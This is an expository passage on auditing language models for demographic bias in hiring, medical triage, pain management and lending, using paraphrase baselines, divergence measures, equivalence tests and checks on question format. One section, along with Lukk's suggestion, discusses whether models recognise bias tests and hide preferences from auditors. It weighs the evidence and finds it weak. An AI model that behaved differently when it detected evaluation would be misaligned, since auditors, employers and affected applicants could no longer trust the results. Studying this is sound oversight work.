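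Any edit that changes gender in a text also changes the wording. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference for a treatment that combines the variable of interest with the means used to change it. A study of how losing ten kilograms affects health has a similar problem, because people can lose the weight through diet, exercise or surgery, and these affect health differently.

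Such a study can only speak of "the effect" of the treatment if all its versions lead to the same outcome. This assumption is called treatment variation irrelevance. For a prompt, it says that

Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for any two wordings k and k′,

where Y(a, k) is the model's output when wording k sets the attribute to a. The assumption failed badly in the earlier comparison of names, labels and dialects.

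Researchers can respond by specifying the treatment so narrowly that its versions no longer matter, by showing that the effect is stable across many versions, or by estimating an average effect over the versions. Yang and colleagues take the last approach, testing whether a set of edits changes a model's answers more, on average, than harmless rewording does.

### A paraphrase of the same size

Their procedure has six steps:

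1. Make the edit, such as a gender swap, and calculate what share of the tokens it changed. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.)
2. Have another language model paraphrase the original text, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Give the model under test all three texts, and record the probability it assigns to each possible answer.
4. For each case, measure how far the edit moved these probabilities, and how far the paraphrase moved them.
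5. Test whether the edit moved them further on average.
6. If there is a reason to expect a disadvantage for one group, test whether the answers moved in that direction.

The matching in the second step matters because paraphrases that change more of the text also change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, changed 6% of its answers on whether a patient could manage at home when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, and 14% when they changed 60% of the tokens. A gender swap that alters three words would look harmless if compared with a paraphrase that rewrites the whole text.

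For the fourth step, Yang and colleagues recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P is the set of answer probabilities for the original text and Q is the set for the changed text, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where M = ½(P + Q) is the average of the two, and

KL(P‖M) = Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k) / M(k)]

adds up the differences over the possible answers k. The JSD is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two sets have no answer in common. For example, if an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%, the JSD is about 0.02. The flip rate would miss this change, because "yes" is the more likely answer both times.

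The fifth step subtracts the paraphrase's JSD from the edit's JSD for each case, then uses a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. Pairing helps because some cases are borderline, and almost any change in wording will shift the model's output on them.

The JSD doesn't show which way an answer moved, so the sixth step fits a regression:

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ.

Here Δᵢ is the model's score for case i after the gender swap minus its score after the paraphrase, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. The value of dᵢ is +1 if the swap turned a man into a woman and −1 if it turned a woman into a man. β will be close to zero if the swaps only move scores at random, and negative if they consistently lower women's scores.

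### Gender in medical exam questions

Yang and colleagues tried this on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender was clinically relevant. An eight-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek-R1 model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence. An auditor who tested only the gender swap might mistake ordinary sensitivity to wording for an effect of gender.

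That is about 137 changed answers against 130. If we treat the two rates as coming from separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

√[(0.149 × 0.851 + 0.141 × 0.859) / 919] ≈ 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. The gap of 0.8 points is only half of that. The researchers' own test, which uses the pairing, also found no significant difference (p = 0.27).

Gender may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2.4 to +4.0 points, so the swap could have changed up to 37 more answers than the paraphrase. A larger model with 70 billion parameters changed its answers less often, but its results did suggest an effect of gender. It changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.04).

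### Old findings with a new baseline

The same comparison weakens some published findings. MedPerturb, which introduced a set of 100 patient descriptions with edited versions, had reported that changing gender and writing style affected language models more than it affected clinicians. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on two Llama models with four kinds of edit: swapping gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty, and adding colourful language. They used three yes-or-no questions and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests.

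Only five of the 120 showed a significantly larger change than the paraphrase did, after a correction for the number of tests. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. When the researchers used an added irrelevant sentence, about a family member coming to the appointment, as the baseline instead of a paraphrase, many more of the style edits appeared to have an effect. But the style edits typically changed more than half of the tokens, so adding a single sentence was too small a change for a fair comparison.

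They also compared the edits with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repetition did, including two gender swaps on the larger model. Twelve of these, including both gender swaps, were not significant when compared with the paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistical tests, which may explain part of the drop.

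Two controls help show whether the many null results arose because the method can't detect anything. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases and the larger one in 96%, and all five measures detected the effect. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. On the smaller model, four of the five measures detected no effect, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). These checks show that the method detects very large effects and usually doesn't flag trivial ones. They are weaker evidence that it could find a modest bias in 100 cases.

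The evidence from Q-Pain is harder to interpret. The dataset contains 50 written cases in which a model must decide whether to give a patient pain relief, and the paper introducing it reported differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large, five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, and in three of those five the model refused pain relief to Asian men more often. Paraphrasing the text also had a significant effect in four of the five. But two significant effects can differ in size or direction, so this doesn't establish that the racial differences were due to wording.

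A regression directly comparing race with paraphrasing found no significant disadvantage for Black or Asian patients in GPT-2 or two newer models. But every edit in that regression changed a White patient into a patient of another race. If paraphrasing itself made the model more or less willing to treat, the estimated effect of race would include that shift. Editing in both directions, as in the gender regression above, avoids this problem.

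### Size and direction

The paraphrase comparison can also miss a large and consistent effect if it measures only the size of the change. DiscrimEval contains 70 scenarios that each ask for a yes-or-no decision about a person. Its creators had found signs of discrimination in Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. Yang and colleagues used it to test two Llama models, comparing a 60-year-old White man with 14 profiles that differed from his in gender, race or age.

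On the larger model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". This increase would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 73%. But none of the 14 contrasts had an effect significantly different from that of the paraphrase on either model.

This null result is weaker than it sounds, because all five measures ignored the direction of the change. Suppose that rewording moves the log-odds up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a racial label does the same but also lowers every answer by 0.5. With 100 cases, the average squared changes would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors. The average changes, keeping their signs, would differ by about 3.5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. Keeping the signs lets the random increases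 and decreases cancel out, leaving the consistent decrease caused by the label.

The researchers didn't run a signed test on DiscrimEval, because each profile differs from a single reference person and the edits don't come in opposite pairs. Their results therefore show that a paraphrase can change answers about as much as a racial label does, but not that it changes them in the same direction. The MedQA and MedPerturb results have the same limitation.

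They ran a signed test on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. In both models, changing the person in the biography from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 compared with paraphrasing the biography. The evidence for this shift was very strong.

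This shift barely affected the flip rate. In the larger model, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. The models were so confident about most biographies that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess in the smaller model's flip rate was no longer significant, but the regression still showed a shift of about the same size.

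The low flip rate should be of little comfort to an employer, because telling professors from nurses is easy, whereas many job applicants are close to the cut-off. For an applicant with a 50% chance of an interview, the same shift would reduce it to 38%.

### When nothing in the prompt changes

Some of the change after an edit comes from randomness in how the model chooses its words. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this randomness for a clinical agent, a system that uses a language model to make a series of decisions about a patient. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything, then compared every pair of runs.

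The agent's decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The researchers call this rate the instability floor and recommend measuring it separately for each decision.

It is tempting to conclude that a flip rate at or below the floor means the model is fair, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. Let p₀ be the probability that the agent prescribes an opioid under one description of the patient, and p₁ the probability under another. With one run of each, the expected flip rate is

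p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀) = ½(f₀ + f₁) + (p₁ − p₀)²,

where f₀ = 2p₀(1 − p₀) and f₁ = 2p₁(1 − p₁) are the floors for the two descriptions. The effect of the description appears only as a square, so a small effect almost vanishes.

For example, suppose the agent prescribes an opioid 50% of the time for White patients and 40% of the time for Black patients. The floors for the two groups are 50% and 48%, which average 49%, and the expected flip rate is 50%. The ten-point disadvantage therefore raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor. An auditor who measured the floor only for White patients would find that both the floor and the flip rate were 50%, and would see no effect.

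Counting the flips in each direction works much better. Among 1,000 patients, we would expect about 300 to get an opioid only in the White version and 200 only in the Black version. If race had no effect, the 500 flips should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 300 to 200 would be very unlikely. This method, McNemar's test, needs only one run of each version per patient. It can still miss effects that cancel out, such as a disadvantage for Black patients with back pain and an equal advantage for those with broken bones.

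A model's temperature controls how freely it varies its choice of words, and auditors can also try to remove the randomness by setting it to zero. In tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues, this eliminated the disagreements in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, but not in the fourth or in a model hosted by an outside company. Setting the temperature to zero also changes the system being tested, because the model then gives its most likely answer. An edit that lowers the probability of treatment from 51% to 49% flips that answer every time, while one that lowers it from 90% to 60% never does. An audit should therefore use a higher temperature if the deployed system does.

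### Keeping the randomness the same

Another option, called coupled sampling, is to keep the randomness but make it identical for both versions. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can work. A language model gives every possible next word w a score ℓ(w). One way to sample a word with the model's probabilities is to draw a random number g(w) for each word from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, and pick the word with the highest total ℓ(w) + g(w). Someone who saves the random numbers can reuse them after changing something else.

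In the opioid example, if the answer is a single "yes" or "no", reusing the random numbers would reduce the expected flip rate from 50% to 10%. Every flip would go against the Black patient, and the flip rate would equal the true difference in treatment.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the Gumbel method to see how a sentence would have turned out if the model itself had been different, for example after an edit meant to make it place the Louvre in Rome. They worked backwards from an observed sentence to random numbers that could have produced it, changed the model, and generated the sentence again. They did not test fairness, but these are the abduction, action and prediction steps of the 2017 fairness definition, with the random numbers as the background factors. As in that definition, the result depends on an assumption that data can't settle, here the choice of the Gumbel method over other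 ways to model the randomness.

Auditors who can't see a model's scores can approximate this by reusing a seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* found that changing the patient's identity typically flipped answers 89% as often with the same seed as with different seeds. Reusing the seed made no real difference in 11 of the 22 model configurations that accepted one, including all those that reasoned at length before answering. One likely reason is that a small change early in a long answer affects everything after it, so the same random numbers soon apply to different sentences.

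Coupled sampling also does not remove sensitivity to wording. If "Danielle" and "Daniel" lead to different scores because one name is more common than the other, the difference will remain when both prompts are run with the same randomness.

### Another name from the same group

An auditor who changes a name can use another name, rather than a paraphrase, as the baseline. Young and Matthews (2026) tested this in *EQUITRIAGE*, a study of emergency triage, where staff rate on a scale from 1 to 5 how urgently each patient needs care. They built 9,346 pairs of patient descriptions from a Boston hospital's records. Each pair had the same symptoms, vital signs and medications, but one description was of a man and the other of a woman.

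All five models in the study gave different urgency levels to the two versions in at least 9.9% of pairs. The researchers had decided in advance that a rate above 5% would show sensitivity to gender beyond random variation. For two of the models, they then changed only the name, replacing it with another of the same gender and race, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. The table shows how often the urgency level changed. The ratio is the number of changes that made the female version less urgent divided by the number that made the male version less urgent.

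| What changed | DeepSeek-V3.1: changed | Ratio | Gemini-3-Flash: changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.7% | 1.34 |
| Gender words only | 11.0% | 1.57 | 19.2% | 1.00 |
| Name only, same gender and race | 9.9% | 1.02 | 18.5% | 0.82 |

DeepSeek's results are the clearer of the two. Replacing one woman's name with another's, or one man's with another's, changed 9.9% of its answers, more than four fifths of the rate for the gender swap. A flip rate above 5% is therefore poor evidence that this model is sensitive to gender. But the direction of the changes suggests a real bias against women that is hard to see from the flip rate alone. Same-gender swaps changed answers almost equally often in each direction, while in the gender swap DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the man as less urgent in about 3.8%. For chest pain, the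 split was 91 to 10.

For Gemini, changing only the name flipped more answers than changing both the name and the gender. This may be partly an artefact, because the researchers ran the single changes through a different online service from the original descriptions. When they submitted 499 descriptions twice through one service, only 0.4% of the answers changed, but this doesn't measure how much answers differ between services.

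A same-group name swap is a better control for a name test than a general paraphrase, because it changes the same part of the text in the same way and leaves the clinical facts unchanged. The auditor should use several names, as in any name test.

### Putting a bound on the difference

A non-significant result may mean that a model treats two groups alike, or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test can help distinguish these two explanations. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. If the whole 90% confidence interval for the measured difference falls within that margin in either direction, the audit has ruled out a larger difference, with the usual 5% risk of error.

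The pain audit, run in November 2026 by the same group as the triage study, used this approach. It gave 17 models the 50 Q-Pain cases and six new ones, with the patient's race and sex either stated or implied by a name. Some models were tested in several configurations, such as with reasoning on and off. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction for the total number of comparisons. Six were significant under a less strict correction within each configuration, and all six favoured Black patients.

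The audit bounded differences in pain ratings more tightly than differences in opioid decisions. On a scale from 0 to 10, it ruled out rating differences of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons. For the percentage of patients offered an opioid, it ruled out a ten-point difference in 229 comparisons, but a five-point difference in only 170. In an earlier stage with just six cases, it couldn't rule out differences of about 20 points. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* therefore reports detecting no difference in opioid decisions, but doesn't claim to prove there is none. The researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance, so they call it exploratory.

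These bounds are better evidence than the audit's flip rates. Changing the patient's identity typically altered answers only half a percentage point more often than repeating the same question did, but by the formula above, an excess that small in a yes-or-no decision could come from a seven-point difference in treatment.

Even a tight bound applies only to the task the auditor set. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied it every time. The audit would have found perfect equality between groups without testing the models' judgement, so the researchers removed the ratings.

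The choice of reference patient can also create a false difference. One model appeared to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, but almost all of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than his, but only 0.01 points higher than those of Todd Walsh, the other White man.

### When the paraphrase changes the meaning

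A paraphrase baseline is fair only if the paraphrases keep the medical meaning of the case. In one MedPerturb case, a 28-year-old woman describes a "somewhat intense" ache in her arms when she sneezes. The paraphrasing model replaced "somewhat" with "fairly" to match a gender swap that changed one token. A doctor might reasonably take a fairly intense pain more seriously. If paraphrases like this change answers for good medical reasons, the baseline will be too high and could hide a real effect of gender. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to keep its meaning.

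The opposite problem can arise with large edits. For edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came close enough to the target, and all the others changed too little. Paraphrases that change too little make an edit's effect look larger by comparison, which might have contributed to the five significant results for colourful language. The gender swaps changed so few tokens that nearly all their paraphrases matched.

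An auditor can reduce both problems by writing several paraphrases of each case and asking an expert to reject any that change a relevant fact. The paraphrases also help if the model's developer doesn't reveal the answer probabilities needed to compute the JSD. The auditor can instead run each version many times and compare how often each answer appears.

### What a rejected applicant could still object to

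Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 78. Danielle, with 75, is rejected, but she would have been interviewed if her name were Daniel. The employer replies that harmless rewording often moves scores by five points too, so the gap is not evidence of bias.

This may be right about how the model treats women in general, but it is a weaker answer to Danielle. If repeated runs confirm both scores, changing only the words that identify her as a woman would have got her an interview. That looks much like the test of discrimination discussed earlier, which is whether the employer would have acted the same way if only the person's group had been different. The fact that the model might also have rejected her over a synonym doesn't make it acceptable to reject her on this basis.

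However, a man could have the same complaint if his score would have been higher under a woman's name. If such cases are equally common for men and women, the model is arbitrary, but it doesn't put women at a disadvantage overall. Both applicants still have good reason to object to being judged on irrelevant wording, and the employer would need to make its scores more stable. If most of the changes go against women, the employer also has a discrimination problem.

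The auditor can examine Danielle's case further by writing 20 paraphrases of each biography and comparing the average scores. If the scores for each biography's paraphrases have a standard deviation of five points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the gap stays near five points, the phrasing of the rest of the biography is unlikely to explain it, although something else about the name "Danielle" still could. If the gap disappears, she probably lost the interview because of a chance combination of her name and the original wording.

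## Choosing the question format and checking whether the model recognises the test

Audits of how language models judge job applicants have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same models. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) contrasts two audits that asked models to rate one person at a time. Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, while Salinas and colleagues found that an overlapping set of models rated these groups less favourably. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, a 2026 study of hiring in Japan, reports that Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all the models preferred women.

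These audits used different models, applications, names and questions, so we can't tell which difference matters by comparing their results. In a single study, Nghiem and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B favoured women when choosing from a set of candidates, but gave women lower salaries when judging candidates individually. Both the question and the number of candidates changed, so either could explain the reversal.

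### One question put to fourteen models

In their June 2026 audit of résumé screening, Gao and colleagues removed some of these differences by asking every model the same question. For each profile in the 24,024 matched pairs, the model answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. The table shows six of the fourteen models.

| Model | Release | "Yes" rate | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) |
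|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model to significantly favour White names, and the only one to significantly favour men. Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers changed how they train models after 2023. That is plausible, but the audit includes only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a general change between generations is weak.

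The gaps in the table also depend on how often a model accepts candidates. When a model accepts 91% of them, few are close enough to the cut-off for a name to matter. On the log-odds scale from the previous section, GPT-3.5-turbo favours White names by about 0.26 and Llama-3.1-8B favours Black names by about 0.12, so the effect is larger in GPT-3.5-turbo even though its gap in percentage points is smaller.

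A yes-or-no question may also miss a gap that another question would reveal. Keita and colleagues asked five models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation for the same résumés. The average salary estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and recruiting role. The job lists favoured management roles only slightly more for men, so an audit that asked only for job lists would have found little difference.

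### Why rating and ranking can disagree

Suppose a model's assessment of an application is 3.8 out of 5 under one name and 3.6 under another. It rates both at 4 if it must give a whole number, and accepts both if it accepts everyone above 3. But if it ranks the two versions side by side, it puts the higher-scoring version ahead every time. The question format can therefore hide a small preference completely or make it look like consistent discrimination.

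Ranking also changes what the experiment measures. When a new name moves one applicant up, another moves down, even though their application hasn't changed. Ranking therefore measures a name's effect relative to the other names on the list, while rating each application in a separate session measures its effect on that application alone.

Neither point explains Lukk's finding, in a test on charitable aid, that a group did better in one format and worse in the other. Lukk wrote appeals for help with rent, medical bills and education, and added names to signal four racial groups and two genders, making 600 versions. Fourteen models rated the appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 between them.

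In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places below White claimants, or about one place lower in every fifteen rankings. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 places lower, though this could be chance, and Black claimants did about as well as White claimants. The direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, whose differences from White claimants were small in both formats.

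When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, most models nearly always split the $10,000 equally, and the average gap between White claimants and other groups was $36. The gap grew to $121 when the appeals also described different situations. Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the first kind of prompt as a test of bias and responded accordingly.

Part of this increase may be a statistical artefact. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so random variation raises the average, just as it raises a flip rate. Equal splits have no such variation, so the comparison doesn't show that the models had $85 of hidden bias.

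### The same comparison in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles per domain from Morla and colleagues' collection and combined each with 40 names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 40,726 requests in total. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

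The researchers planned 36 comparisons: Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones, and women against men, in three domains and three formats. None was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The main test, which they set before collecting the data, was whether the hiring result for Black applicants differed between rating and ranking. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17.

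That interval is wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's, so the main test provides little evidence by itself. The choice of group was also odd, because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black claimants.

Ratings for Black names were still 0.047 points higher in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, and both intervals exclude zero before correction. A small advantage for Black names in these models seems more likely than none, which would fit the results for most of the later models in Gao and colleagues' audit.

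In the yes-or-no format, the gap in hiring was only −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to +0.2. This narrow interval suggests that the name almost never changed the decision on any of the 12 profiles, perhaps because few were borderline. Gao and colleagues' 6,006 job postings probably produced many more borderline cases.

### How much the null result rules out

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their analysis could detect a bias by adding disparities of known size to the triage rankings and trying to recover them.

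| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the two smallest can't be distinguished from zero, and Lukk's effects were that small. Planting a disparity in the results checks only the statistics, not whether the models connected the names with the intended groups. The researchers did not measure whether they did, and earlier experiments give reason to doubt it.

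Equivalence tests give stronger evidence. The researchers used Lukk's effects as the margins, which were 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings. In hiring, they ruled out a rating difference between Black and White names of more than 0.084 points. The ranking data from the first 150 groups of four applications were too imprecise, so they added 600 more groups and could then rule out a difference of more than 0.052 places. They reported the extra data separately because they had decided to collect it after seeing the first estimate.

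The ranking results for lending and triage are much less informative. The next table gives the smallest difference between Black and White names that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting.

| Format | Lukk's effect | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (points) | 0.090 | 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| Ranking (places) | 0.067 | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.232 |

A ranking penalty as large as Lukk's could easily have gone unnoticed in lending or triage. The paper's claim that its hiring data exclude "any" ranking penalty of that size is too strong, because the bound comes from comparing Black and White names, and the penalty Lukk found fell on Asian claimants.

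Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original appeals to their five models. Black claimants again did better in ratings and Asian claimants worse in rankings, but the intervals for both differences included zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the charity appeals. It may also depend partly on the ranking instructions, because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties and say that earlier audits forced models to rank applicants without them.

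### The advantage of being listed first

In the rankings, the first applicant on the list gained an average of 0.11 places, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. This is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference. These results aren't enough to conclude that position matters more than demographic group, because the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero. But an auditor who always listed the White applicant first could report a racial gap of about 0.11 places that came entirely from the order.

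Rotating the names through every position, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, prevents this. The problem may be worse for longer lists. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models increasingly chose earlier options as lists grew, in tests with up to 160 options. Reversing the option numbers suggested that the cause was the order of the options, not a preference for particular numbers.

An auditor can cancel out the effect of position, but an employer's system may not. If the system lists applicants alphabetically, and surnames starting with certain letters are more common in one group, the order could disadvantage that group even if the model ignored race.

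### What models say the test is for

Vohra and Ravikiran used four kinds of ranking to find out whether models treat obvious tests of bias differently. Some rankings contained one application under four names from different racial groups. Others contained one application under four names from the same group, with only a hobby or neighbourhood changed. In the disguised rankings, the applications differed in both quality and the race suggested by the name. In the placebo rankings, the applications also differed in quality, but all the names came from one group.

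In a new session, the researchers showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. They either let it answer in its own words or gave it five options, one of which was a test of fairness or demographic bias.

| Ranking | All four tied | Called a fairness test, own words | Called a fairness test, from options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, different races | 100% | 89% | 100% |
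| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Different applications, different races | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Different applications, one group | 0% | 5% | 74% |

The models also tied applications that differed only in a hobby (second row), which makes it less likely that the 100% ties in the first row come from models hiding a racial preference from the auditor. Equal ranks are the right answer for identical qualifications, and the instructions allowed them. But the models called the hobby comparisons fairness tests as often as those in the first row, so the experiment can't separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of seeing the same application four times.

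An employer can learn little from the ties about how a model will treat real applicants, who rarely send in identical applications. The disguised rankings are closer to ordinary use. Models almost never described them as fairness tests in their own words, and the researchers still found no clear preference for any group. If the models had a large bias that they suppressed only in obvious tests, it should have appeared in these rankings. The rankings could still have missed a small bias, or one that appears only in more realistic contexts (covered in a later section).

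The last column shows how much the wording of the question matters. Models picked the fairness option for 74% of the placebo rankings, which contain no demographic comparison, so offering the option apparently suggested the answer. The open question may undercount recognition, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Vohra and Ravikiran treat the two figures as upper and lower limits, but a simple keyword rule scored the open answers and nobody independently checked it.

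Other research supports this caution. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. All did much better than chance, but questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another. They also distinguish recognising a test when asked from thinking about it unprompted during a task. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal inside six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones but barely correlated with whether the model mentioned being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues from experiments on one small model that such a signal can simply reflect the layout of a prompt.

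There is better evidence that prompts resembling a bias test change the result, whatever the reason. Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, asked six open models to complete sentences about people with certain physical attributes. In one experiment, they changed "the word that immediately comes to mind" to "the gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind". Across their tests, cues like this made the models use "they" more often and "he" less often. Small changes to prompts from earlier studies also often shifted or reversed the measured bias. But asking for a gendered pronoun changes the question as well as hinting at its purpose, and Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models recognised the test.

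The safest approach for an auditor is to use the deployed system's format and submit each version in a separate session, so that the model never sees both together. In Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, models never described single applications as fairness tests in their own words. When they had to choose from a list of options, they still picked the fairness test 10% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

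### An apparent reversal that came from the applications

Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether rewording the rating instructions changed their hiring results, and at first it seemed to. With the original instructions, Black names averaged 3.20 and White names 3.15, but with one of the new versions, Black names averaged 3.01 and White names 3.43. Taken at face value, the rewording had turned a slight advantage for Black names into a large disadvantage.

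The real cause was the way a program had matched names with applications for this smaller test. Suppose a program goes through a list of 12 applications and a list of 40 names in step, returning to the top of each list after reaching the end. Because 4 divides both 12 and 40, the first application is paired with only ten of the names (1, 5, 9 and so on). If every fourth name on the list belongs to the same racial group, that application always appears under names from that group.

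Similarly, the Black names here ended up on weaker applications. Under the original instructions, those applications had averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones that got White names, a gap of −0.43. With the new wording, the gap was −0.42. When the researchers gave every application the same number of names from each group, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

In causal terms, the quality of the application had become a confounder. A swap test avoids confounders because the auditor decides which name goes on which application, but this works only if the assignment doesn't link names to application quality. Repeating the faulty schedule with more requests would only have made the wrong answer more precise. An auditor can catch the mistake by first scoring every application under the same conditions, then comparing the average scores of the applications assigned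 to each group. This check is most important when the auditor uses only a subset of the pairings, because a full design that pairs every name with every application is balanced, but a sample from it may not be.

### How long a verdict lasts

A sound audit can still go out of date, because most employers use models that another company controls. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured this with 248,400 requests over 13 months. Models from five providers read a pitch for a start-up and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in their universities and their names, which signalled gender and origin.

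Of the four models in the first round, in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same identifier a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts and measured nine effects. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and an advantage of 0.30 for French names over White American ones disappeared. Taken together, the nine effects had changed significantly, but no single change remained significant in the stricter analysis, which treated each name as one observation. A repeat five weeks later showed no detectable change. The model's behaviour therefore probably changed over the year, but it is uncertain which effects changed.

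Replacing a model can change the result more. DeepSeek's older model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor narrowed the difference in amounts to about €9,000 but widened the gap in funding rates to 33 percentage points, so an auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement.

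Despite all these changes, founders from elite universities and female founders had an advantage in all 16 runs of the main pitch. But the racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit reversed between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Earlier results may therefore suggest what to look for in a new model, but they can't replace testing it.

New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year. Facchini found that no provider promised more than six months' notice before withdrawing a model, and that OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months in cases where their policies stated six. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, not in the model's responses.

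Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever a provider announces a change, and recording which model answered each request. These steps would catch most model replacements, but providers can also change how they run a model without changing its name. The advantage Claude Fable 5.1 gave elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks under the same identifier. Facchini repeated that test only once, so the rise may have been temporary. An employer could submit a fixed set of paired applications every few weeks to help show whether such a change lasts.

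## Tracing a group difference through a causal model

Employers and regulators often measure the gap in success rates between real applicants from two groups instead of running a swap test. The two methods can give different results, and explaining why requires a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to every other variable it directly affects.

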